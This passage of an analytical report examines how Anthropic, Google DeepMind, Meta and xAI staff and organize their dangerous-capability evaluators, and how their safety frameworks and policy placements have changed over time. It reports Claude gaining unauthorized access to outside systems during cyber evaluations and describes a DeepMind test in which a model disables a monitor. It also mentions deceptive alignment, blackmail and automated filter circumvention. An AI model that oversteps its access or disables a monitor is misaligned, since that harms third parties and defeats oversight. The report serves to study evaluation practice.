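The team still has work to do, though, because once a model is at Level 3, someone has to show that it does not belong at Level 4, and do so again for each stronger successor. Precaution may also replace measurement, since a company that protects every borderline model anyway has less reason to pay for the slow, expensive trials that would show how dangerous each one is.

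### Eleven people, then about fifteen

In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal's Sam Schechner reported that the team had grown to 11 people, according to a summary on the news site Ben's Bites. Goldman counted about 15 researchers in September 2025.

Anthropic as a whole grew much faster. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes its numbers for the end of 2024 and September 2026 from the company's securities filing. Fortune (2025) gave a figure for December 2025.

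| Date | Frontier Red Team | All of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 | About 940 |
| September 2025 | About 15 | |
| December 2025 | | About 2,300 |
| September 2026 | | About 5,300 |

The team made up about 1.2% of the company in December 2024 and, if Anthropic grew steadily through 2025, about 0.8% by September 2025. It would have needed about 62 people to return to 1.2% by September 2026. It seems to have been far smaller than that in early 2026, when Anthropic described it as a "small, focused technical research team" in a job advert titled *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*.

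Figures for earlier years are less reliable. Fortune put the whole company at around 500 people in late 2023. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that it had grown from 85 people at the start of the year, apparently 2023, to 300. Either way, Anthropic was hiring quickly when it adopted its policy, so if the team expanded at that time, that would not by itself show that the policy caused the growth.

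The falling share shows that Anthropic did not expand the team as fast as the rest of the company. The team may still have been large enough, since a test for hacking ability takes about as much work at a company of 5,000 people as at one of 1,000, and many of Anthropic's new employees presumably sell or maintain products.

Money can hardly have limited the team's size. The advert offered between $320,000 and $850,000 a year, the top of which is well above the $555,000 that OpenAI offered its next head of Preparedness. Fifteen people at the highest salary would cost $12.75 million a year, while Anthropic's personnel expenses, including stock, were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026. A shortage of suitable people is a more plausible limit, though Anthropic may also have wanted to keep the team small.

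### Evaluators in a policy division

When Goldman described the team in September 2025, it belonged to Anthropic's policy division under Jack Clark, a cofounder who had earlier led policy work at OpenAI. The company's other safety and security teams reported to its technical leaders. They included the safeguards team, which works on getting Claude to recognize and refuse harmful requests. Goldman found that the comparable groups at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were organizationally closer to security and research.

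Clark called the placement "very intentional". He wanted the team to produce evidence for public debate as well as for decisions inside the company, and Anthropic asked it to publish what it found. Graham knew of no other team whose job was to find these risks as fast as possible and tell the world about them. In August 2025 the team launched a blog called Red, which Anthropic hoped would be useful to policymakers, civil society and other AI researchers. Its articles that year covered biological risk, hacking competitions, an office shop that Claude managed for about a month, and an experiment with a robot dog. By December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 39 posts under the team's name.

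Anthropic had never published some of its hardest cybersecurity tests, and Clark was confident in them because no model could have learned the answers online. Outsiders can therefore read the scores but cannot check the questions. The scores still influence policy. Anthropic told the White House that it expected "really powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027", and Clark said this forecast came directly from the team's tests.

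#### The charge of marketing and lobbying

Jen Weedon, a lecturer at Columbia University who studies AI red teaming, told Goldman that a red team's place in the organization shapes its incentives. She thought that putting Anthropic's team under policy probably gave the company leverage in Washington and showed how talk of safety "doubles as strategy". Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department staffer and defense technology executive, described the same effect as a business advantage. In her experience, companies that put safety and transparency first help shape the rules, and trusted companies get the most valuable government work.

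Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of regulatory capture, or frightening lawmakers into adopting rules that would hurt Anthropic's rivals. Amodei called this "an outrageous lie". Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* that Graham, the team's leader, later called for such standards, in July 2026, and warned that models can hack systems, blackmail users and attempt to improve themselves.

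In his reply, Clark conceded part of the charge. He expected the team's work to eventually lead to a far larger market for AI, but said its main purpose was to learn about safety, not to help sell products. He also hoped publishing would inspire others to work on the same risks.

Outsiders cannot easily check evaluators' motives, but they can consider which way each reporting line would bias the results. Evaluators who report to a policy chief have some reason to exaggerate a model's abilities, since alarming findings get attention, while those who report to a product chief have some reason to understate them. Exaggeration is the safer mistake in a release decision, because it leads to safeguards the model did not need. It does more harm in a public debate, because lawmakers cannot rerun secret tests. The policy division was therefore a better place for the team's work on releases than for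 its work on public opinion.

A company may also prefer results that are alarming about AI in general but reassuring about the model it is selling. Moving the team to another division would not remove that incentive, because the whole company shares it. Independent testers who see the original data are a better remedy.

Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, said a practical test would be whether Anthropic put its business interests second when its policy team raised a legitimate national security concern. Anthropic did so on a small scale when it delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days, which is significant in a fast-moving market but far less serious than losing a major product.

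Other critics doubt the tests themselves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, does not think anyone knows how to test such systems safely and effectively. If he is right, a different manager or a larger team would help only a little. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought catastrophic risks were overblown, which would mean Anthropic was spending too much on the problem.

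### The changes of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic softened the central commitment of its scaling policy, which Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) called "a remarkable reversal" for a company that had presented itself as the industry's conscience. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to the policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic also changed the rules on how it reviews these reports and what it may redact from them.

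On March 11 Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, which combines the Frontier Red Team with two other research groups. Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research studies its effects on jobs and the economy. Clark leads the Institute as Head of Public Benefit. In the same announcement, Anthropic put Sarah Heck in charge of a separate Public Policy organization, which promotes the company's positions on matters such as transparency, energy prices and export controls.

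This addresses part of Weedon's objection, since the evaluators now work in a different organization from the staff who promote Anthropic's positions to governments. But they still report to Clark, and the Institute's stated goal is to tell the world what Anthropic is learning, so the team is as close to publicity as it was before.

Anthropic said it would expand all three groups, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) also reported this plan. The three founding hires Anthropic named were a specialist to lead work on AI and the rule of law and two people for economics. None was joining the Frontier Red Team, so the announcement is evidence that Anthropic intended to enlarge the team, but not that the team had grown.

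#### From testing to defense

The 2026 advert shows how the team's work was changing. Like the autonomy advert from the same year, it put self-improving and highly autonomous systems first, especially those with "cyberphysical capabilities". Anthropic expected models to match or even surpass experts in several areas of cybersecurity during 2026. The new researcher would run experiments to draw out and measure a model's hacking abilities, but also build tools that find and repair software flaws, and prepare demonstrations for policymakers. Someone who spent most of the week on repair tools would not strictly be evaluation staff, so a headcount of the team may overstate how many people test models for dangerous capabilities.

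Biology has become less prominent in the team's public descriptions of its work. In 2025 the team's blog listed its subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page listed national security in place of biosecurity. Recent projects on that page include a service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software, machine-checked proofs about programs, and a study of the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.3, another developer's model. National security can include biological weapons, so the team may still test for them. The change is still striking because a biological result had caused the team's best-known delay.

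These changes suggest that the policy's requirements were not the main reason for the team. If they had been, the team should have shrunk after February 2026 or turned to writing risk reports. Anthropic instead promised to expand it and recruited people for defensive research that goes well beyond deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's decisions are consistent with the team having existed before the policy and having its own purposes. They are also consistent with a commercial motive, since Anthropic could sell its models' ability to repair software.

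### Who runs the tests and writes the risk reports

The August Risk Report covers far more than the Frontier Red Team's usual subjects. It spends more than 60 pages on its first threat model, misalignment in high-stakes settings, in which a model with harmful aims of its own might act on them while doing important work. In those pages, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, describes how it monitors their use inside the company, and includes Claude's review of the assessment.

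Much of this evidence has to come from people who study models' behavior and monitor their use, whoever drafts the report. Anthropic describes the Alignment team's job, on that team's page, as testing whether models stay honest and harmless and managing the risks of unexpected behavior. It describes the Frontier Red Team's job, on that team's page, as finding the full extent of what models can do. Together, the two teams appear to cover most of what the report needs on autonomy. It is less clear who runs the tests for biological and chemical weapons, because Anthropic's short descriptions of its research teams do not assign these tests to any of them.

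Anthropic has automated some other testing. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal met on October 6, almost three months early. The system tests safeguards rather than dangerous capabilities, but it shows one way a company can test much more without hiring many more testers.

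More testing also requires more supervision. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published under the Frontier Red Team's name on July 30, described three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. An outside partner had built the test environments. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude access to the open internet.

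Anthropic's Alignment team examined the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic discovered only after finding more transcripts in August. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including all of the Frontier Red Team's, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial scan, a task that would have taken one person working full time about 77 years at one minute per transcript.

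## Google DeepMind's dangerous capability evaluators

Google DeepMind developed many of its dangerous capability evaluations inside an existing group of alignment researchers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic set up new teams. DeepMind has had a safety team for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) since 2016. In May 2023, two months before the White House commitments, DeepMind researchers and co-authors from other organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They argued that developers need to test both whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether it is inclined to use them for harm. Alignment researchers already studied models' inclinations, so their group was a natural place to start both kinds of testing.

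### The 2024 test suite

The 2023 paper set out principles, and in March 2024 DeepMind published a set of tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Mary Phuong and her co-authors ran the tests on Google's Gemini 1.0 models in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (similar to autonomous replication) and self-reasoning (a model's ability to reason about its own situation). They found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs. DeepMind's safety team believed this was the broadest set of such tests published so far, and later ran it on Gemini 1.5 and on Gemma 2, an open-weight model.

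Phuong explained how the tests worked in a 2024 talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*. For cybersecurity, an AI agent worked alone on three sets of "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking puzzles designed mostly for fun and training. For persuasion, volunteers talked to a model that tried to win their trust, manipulate them covertly, keep up a lie, or openly argue them into something against their own interest. Self-proliferation tasks included setting up an email account and building a product people would pay for. In one self-reasoning test, the model had to write an angry email containing a swear word while a monitor blocked swear words. To succeed, it had to notice the monitor and disable it.

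The four areas, none of which covered biology, required different kinds of work. The persuasion studies needed people to recruit volunteers, while the hacking and self-proliferation tests needed engineers to build an agent and an environment for it to work in.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, which followed Gemini 1.0 Ultra by two or three months, scored about 20% higher on most tests and about 10% higher on some measures of persuasion. Phuong's colleagues then spent a few weeks trying to improve the model's performance and raised its scores by roughly another 30%. This is a strong argument for having enough evaluators, because a team without those weeks would have understated the model's capabilities.

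The tests were also too easy. Phuong said they were "definitely not at the threshold" at which DeepMind would consider radical action justified, and that the link between the tests and the threats they represented was very rough. A model that passed could still be far from dangerous, so DeepMind needed harder tests and a way to estimate how soon models would become dangerous. Her team tried three ways of measuring partial progress. It broke tasks into smaller steps, had a person choose the best of several options for the model, and calculated the probability that the model would produce a human's solution. Researchers can use these together to measure how much help a model needs to finish a task, and track that over time even while the model fails every attempt. In late 2023, DeepMind also asked experienced forecasters when models would reach critical levels. For some levels, they predicted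 2025 or 2027.

### The Frontier Safety team

By August 2024 the group had become the AGI Safety & Alignment team, which had two main parts. AGI Alignment worked on subjects such as interpretability and amplified oversight (helping people supervise AI systems more capable than they are). Frontier Safety developed and ran the dangerous capability evaluations and worked on Google's safety policy. Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the combined team, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was its executive sponsor.

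The combined team reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024. Asked how large it was, a member said that anything "between 30 and 50" was defensible, depending on whom one counted. The two growth rates, which multiply to about 1.90 (1.39 × 1.37), give the following estimates for earlier dates.

| Date | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 16 | 26 |
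| Start of 2024 | 22 | 36 |
| August 2024 | 30 | 50 |

These numbers include alignment researchers, so they are an upper limit on the evaluators in this team. They leave out people elsewhere in DeepMind who worked on the safety of current products. The team did not say how many people ran evaluations, but it named three "big bets": amplified oversight, frontier safety and interpretability. Purely as an illustration, an even split among them would put 10 to 17 people on frontier safety in August 2024, some of whom would have been writing policy or modeling threats.

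The team was already growing before Google first published its frontier safety framework in May 2024. By the estimates above, it gained 6 to 10 people in 2023 and 8 to 14 in less than eight months of 2024. Growth may have sped up because preparing and carrying out the framework created jobs, but Google's increased spending on all kinds of AI after the success of ChatGPT could explain it equally well. Without separate figures for Frontier Safety, it is impossible to tell whether evaluators drove the increase.

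It is also hard to show that evaluation took people away from alignment research. The team kept working on oversight and interpretability, and published extensively on both. It did stop working on "science of deep learning", the study of why training produces the results it does, saying that its hopes for improving safety this way had mostly not worked out and that it had more promising things to do. Evaluation may have been one of them, but the team did not mention moving anyone.

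Evaluators had less freedom than their colleagues. In early 2025 the team said that researchers could generally choose their own projects if they could make a case for them and find collaborators, but that Frontier Safety assigned people to tasks somewhat more often. This makes sense for work that a product launch may depend on. The team had once favored whatever research seemed most important. It was now moving toward work that DeepMind would eventually use or that needed a large company's resources, such as huge amounts of computing power, and evaluating unreleased models meets both conditions.

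The early 2025 hiring round focused first on engineers. Engineering applicants did not need a doctorate, and no applicant needed to have read hundreds of alignment papers, so the team was prepared to recruit from outside the small field of safety research. It said its biggest shortage by far was people. For increases of less than 25%, it expected adding people to be about ten times as useful as adding the same percentage of computing power. Even so, it expected no other public hiring round that year. About ten of its members were also supervising outside researchers, who numbered roughly 50 over the previous year. The team has not given a later headcount to compare with the 2024 range.

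### How Google's early warnings work

The Frontier Safety team led the writing of Google's policy. Because Google puts its models into many products, the team needed agreement from far more parts of the company than a team at a startup with one chatbot would.

The policy's capability thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets each level by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. For example, a model reaches the level for cyberattacks if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. One of the levels for AI research applies to a model that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

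Staff cannot test a model continuously during development, so it could pass a critical level between assessments. Google therefore sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. Its staff run threat-specific "early warning evaluations" and try to give the model the tools and computing power that a real user would. If the results and expert opinion put the model over the alert threshold, staff analyze how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response plan.

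The plan will usually involve stronger safeguards. But if staff decide that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, they may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when a test proves too easy, a known problem with the 2024 suite. But it also gives the evaluators considerable discretion over their own threshold, and someone who wanted a launch to go ahead would have a reason to press them to move it.

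The amount of testing depends mainly on launches. Google requires a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version of the same model needs another full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the earlier case for safety. Staff judge this from general benchmarks after each additional round of training, and may also run a few automated tests. Testers are therefore busiest around new models, with quicker checks in between. Anthropic's original timetable instead required at least one evaluation every three months, which kept testers busy even when no release was due.

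To assess a model's AI research ability, Google may also use records of how much its models have already sped up its own work. It reasons that an outside group might try harder than Google to get biological or hacking skills out of a model, but is unlikely to try harder to speed up AI development.

### What each version added

The first version, dated May 17, 2024, covered seven threat models, according to *Dangerous Capability Evals*. Two were for biology, one in which a model helps amateurs and one in which it helps experts. Google's evaluators therefore had to add tests for biology, which was outside the four areas their paper covered, and make the existing tests harder.

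Critics complained that the first version contained no real commitments. Google promised to "formulate a response plan" when a model triggered a warning, but did not say what it would do. The team conceded that commitments were missing, explaining that the science was at an early stage and best practices would have to develop. It thought the important thing was to get the work done, and pointed to tests on Gemini 1.5 that it believed were enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. This is a fair defense of the evaluators, but it does not answer the critics, who wanted to know what would happen after a worse result.

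Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* introduced version 2 on February 4, 2025. The new version partly met the objection by requiring staff to write a safety case when a model reached a critical level for misuse. This was a reasoned argument that safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and a governance body had to approve it before general release. Version 2 also added deceptive alignment, the danger that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. This made self-reasoning, which evaluators had studied as a research topic, part of company policy. The safety team planned to develop more tests of self-reasoning and stealth that year, along with monitors to catch a model misusing those abilities.

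The announcement of version 2 credited 47 people, including five who developed the update and nine who provided leadership. Most were probably not evaluators, so the list is better evidence of how many people helped write the policy than of how many carry it out.

Version 3, announced on September 22, 2025 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), added a critical level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier. Google's evaluators already had experience with persuasion studies, but the new level concerned changing what people do over a series of interactions, which is more expensive to test than a single conversation. Google still called the level exploratory in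 2026. Version 3 also extended safety case reviews to some large deployments inside Google of models advanced enough to speed up AI research, which gave staff something to review before any product launch.

In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 17, 2026, Google added two Tracked Capability Levels, which mark the point where a model could cause significant but not severe harm. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, and a model reaches it when Google can no longer rule out that the model might significantly undermine human control. These levels give evaluators a lower threshold to test against in both areas. Once a model reaches the stealth and situational awareness level, staff have to reassess the risk periodically, including the risk from using the model inside Google, so some of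 the work continues between launches.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework does not specify how many evaluators the company must have or where in the company they must work. Version 3.1 assigns decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without naming a team. Google can therefore reorganize its evaluators without breaking its own policy, as OpenAI can under the second version of its framework.

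### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on March 25, 2025, without a model card. Critics accused the company of breaking its 2023 promise at the White House to publish safety reports on major new models. Google answered that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a card about three weeks after the release. Critics objected that the card lacked detail and did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google in an open letter of also breaking its international promises, and Google replied that it was keeping them.

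If Google's answer is accurate, the evaluators had finished at least some of their work on time, and the delay came in writing up the results or getting them approved. Too few staff or a decision to put the launch first could have caused that delay. The public could not check either explanation, because the document that should have described the tests was missing. Calling the model "experimental" was also a weak defense, since members of the public were already using it.

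Under version 3.1 of the framework, a public release counts as an external deployment whatever the company calls it, so it should require an assessment beforehand unless Google judges the release low-risk. That would settle part of this dispute today, but the framework sets no deadline for publishing the results.

### Evaluators outside the alignment group

By 2026 Google was dividing evaluation into narrower jobs. Google DeepMind advertised for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment* to join a London team that identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It also had a Frontier Safety Mitigation team, whose engineers build safeguards against misuse, design evaluations and attack the company's models. Another advert, online in August, was for a scientist to work on risk modeling and governance under the framework. DeepMind would accept a doctorate in economics or philosophy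 as well as in science or engineering, and offered a salary of up to $300,000 a year before bonus and shares.

Evaluators for biological, chemical and nuclear risks worked in at least one other part of the company. Google DeepMind advertised for an engineer in "AI Responsibility" to build and maintain evaluations and safeguards for these risks. It also advertised for a *Nuclear Engineer (2 year Fixed Term Contract)* on the ReDI team (Responsible Development and Innovation). That advert compared the job to writing exams for students, except that AI models take them. The results help decision-makers judge whether a release is safe.

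Counting only the Frontier Safety team would therefore miss some of Google's evaluators. The growth of evaluation inside the alignment group is also only part of the company's history, though it is the part Google has published the most about.

### The 2026 transfer to global affairs

News emerged in August 2026 that Google would move an "AI responsibility" team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The move was due in early September as part of a wider reorganization, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Earlier in August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) had announced other changes at DeepMind in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

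The transfer affects people who test for dangerous capabilities. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story after seeing an internal email and message board discussions, reported that the team's duties included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, a summary of that report by the free-expression campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech, adds that the team studied how people interact with chatbots and the psychological effects. The 90 people were therefore not all evaluators, so adding them to the 30 to 50 in the alignment group would not give a correct total for Google.

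The Frontier Safety team may have stayed in DeepMind. *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an unsigned Daily News summary, reports that safety teams covering model behavior, privacy and security would remain there, but it does not mention Frontier Safety by name. DeepMind's recruiting that summer is consistent with keeping much of this expertise. One advert, *Threat Modeler Lead, Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear, and Explosives*, was for someone in London to design evaluations in the subjects the departing team tested. But the adverts were posted before the reorganization, so they cannot show who reported to whom afterward.

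Some members of the responsibility team feared that they would lose their independence and their contact with Gemini's developers, and that without this contact they might not know which questions to ask. Several asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. The company denied that its safety work would suffer. It said that many of its teams work on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on its models and products.

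Google had used the opposite argument two years earlier. In April 2024, it moved responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to *Building for our AI future*. Sitting with other responsibility staff and sitting with developers have different advantages, but the 2024 argument is stronger for dangerous capability evaluations, because getting a model to show what it can do takes knowledge that its developers have.

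Anthropic had separated its evaluators from its public policy staff that March. Google's transfer brought some of its evaluators closer to such staff.

The team would keep its access to DeepMind's computing resources, according to Daily News. That access lets it continue running its existing tests but helps it less in designing new ones.

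## The Seoul commitments and the developers that started later

On May 21, 2024, during an AI summit in Seoul, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had frontier safety frameworks, though Google's was only four days old. The other thirteen promised to publish one. They were Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. This group included companies from South Korea, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, whereas nearly all the signatories of the earlier White House commitments had been American.

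### What the companies promised

Under the most demanding part of the agreement, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company would not develop or release a model if no safeguards could keep its risk below a set threshold. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and give examples of models that would cross them. It would assess its models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training, and check how close each one was to a threshold. Like Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2023 policies, and unlike the White House commitments, the Seoul text therefore made release depend on test results.

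The companies also promised internal and external red teaming for severe threats, and "sufficient resources" to carry out their commitments, though the text does not define "sufficient". They agreed to be open with the public about how they carry out these promises, including the one about resources, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. A signatory therefore needs one of these reasons to keep the size of its testing staff secret.

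The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company with weaker models could argue that it had nothing to assess yet, as it could have under the first version of the White House commitments.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

The companies had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. By March 2025, four more companies had joined, for a total of twenty signatories, and METR counted twelve published frameworks. The count was still twelve in December 2025, when METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* reported the following.

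| | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

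Whether a company met the deadline depends on how much its document had to contain. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported nine days after the deadline that ten of the original sixteen companies had not fully kept the promise. Meta and xAI were among them, although METR counts both as having published frameworks. Ten of the original signatories published frameworks, and if these included all six companies that satisfied The Midas Project, the group considered the other four incomplete. xAI's February document was a draft, and the company did not publish a full version until August. The Midas Project's highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and it found risk thresholds vague even at OpenAI and Microsoft.

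The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no safety frameworks in June 2026, more than two years after they signed the Seoul commitments.

### Who reports testing for dangerous capabilities

The same Index offers the broadest public comparison of companies' tests. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. It used model cards, research papers, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five companies answered (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai). Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment. Each expert decided how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

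The institute could not check what companies said about themselves, and it acknowledged that it can be hard to tell a company that discloses little from one that does little. The grades also reflect the experts' opinions about which risks deserve attention. The lists of tests behind the grades are more useful for a study of staffing, and the table gives them for the six companies outside the leading three.

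| Company and model | Signed at Seoul | Has a framework | Biology and chemistry tests | Cybersecurity tests | AI research tests | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported | D- |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Yes | No | No details | One public benchmark, not used to assess risk | None reported | F |
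| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | Yes | No | None reported | None reported | None reported | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No | No | None reported | None reported | None reported | F |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | No | None reported | None reported | None reported | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. Even they reported no uplift studies on the flagship models in the Index. Anthropic had run two such studies on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and an outside laboratory had tested whether language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices with laboratory work. Evaluators may have lacked time for such demanding studies before each release.

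### Meta

Meta changed more than the other companies that started later. Its first framework, the Frontier AI Framework, was among those that The Midas Project judged inadequate. By 2026 Meta had a new policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which was in its second version, and had published a long safety and preparedness report on Muse Spark. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Index.

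The Muse Spark report describes substantial testing in biology and chemistry. Meta tested the model's scientific knowledge and its ability to find mistakes in laboratory procedures and carry out scientific tasks with software tools. Because it ran sensitive tests on isolated computers without outside tools, Meta treated those results as a minimum estimate of what the model could do. It also tested a version trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Meta could not rule out that the model without safeguards would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack, so it rated that model "high risk". It added safeguards and judged that they reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

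To test cybersecurity skills, Meta gave the model a standard hacker's toolkit and allowed it up to 30 attempts at each puzzle in one set. Meta also ran each task in one AI research test ten times. It concluded that the model could not yet do the long, creative work that would speed up AI development beyond Meta's ability to evaluate it.

The Future of Life Institute asked Meta about its safety teams and the number of technical staff in each. Meta named two teams but gave no staff numbers. They were a "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" in Meta Superintelligence Labs, its advanced AI division, and an AI Security Team. A total might have included alignment researchers as well as evaluation staff, since the first team's name covers both kinds of work.

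Meta's new framework commits the company to regularly assess whether its own internal use of frontier models could cause a catastrophe, which may give its evaluators plenty to do between launches. The framework does less to help them stop a release. Reviewers objected that Meta does not disclose its thresholds, that the framework narrows the risks it covers, and that the board has no power over deployment.

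The Seoul promise explains why Meta published a framework by February 2025, but it is a weaker explanation for Meta's work on Muse Spark more than a year later. Reviewers noticed that the company's attitude to the risks of advanced AI shifted after a change of leadership. The new leaders may have wanted better tests regardless of what the company had signed, and new state laws were also starting to require such reports.

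### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how few people a framework can require. For most of 2025 its safety team consisted of two or three people, according to two of the people interviewed for The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. The newspaper compared this with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, which covers safeguards as well as testing. The number of people whose main job was evaluation may therefore have been smaller still.

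xAI nevertheless completed its Risk Management Framework that August and published a model card for Grok 4.1 in November. The card reports tests of biological and chemical knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting, hacking, deception and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Several of these are benchmarks that outside researchers built, including WMDP, a set of questions about weapons-related knowledge, and CyBench, a set of hacking puzzles. Two or three people can run existing benchmarks on a new model. They would struggle to design new ones in several subjects, recruit participants for an uplift study, or spend weeks trying to improve the model's performance.

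Meta's report covers its three main subjects in about 55 pages, while xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 covers all of its tests in about three. Length is a poor measure of quality, but Meta's extra pages describe work that xAI did not report, such as tests of AI research ability. xAI's card also does not assign the model a risk level, and reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

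In its survey reply for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, xAI rated its framework as substantially implemented. That rating may have been accurate if the framework required little. Even so, a company's account of its own progress is not reliable evidence of staffing.

#### After the merger with SpaceX

xAI merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026. That February the company lost Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who had led its research and safety work. He was one of two cofounders and at least six other researchers to leave within a few weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*. The day after Ba announced his departure, Musk told staff that xAI would have four core areas: the Grok chatbot and voice product, coding, video, and an AI software company called Macrohard. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg's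 *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). None of the four areas is safety, though safety staff could work within any of them.

Former employees gave a much bleaker account. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, one said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes a former employee who called safety a "dead org at xAI". Both articles rely on interviews by The Verge, so they do not corroborate each other. The claim of "zero" safety is also hard to reconcile with the model card, because someone had to produce it. The former employees were probably right that safety had little influence, since The Washington Post's separate sources described a tiny team and the reviewers found no way for a test result to affect a decision.

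The July 2026 Index found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team" at xAI and urged the company to build one. For the first time since the Index began, xAI did not answer the survey. Its ranking fell from fourth to seventh.

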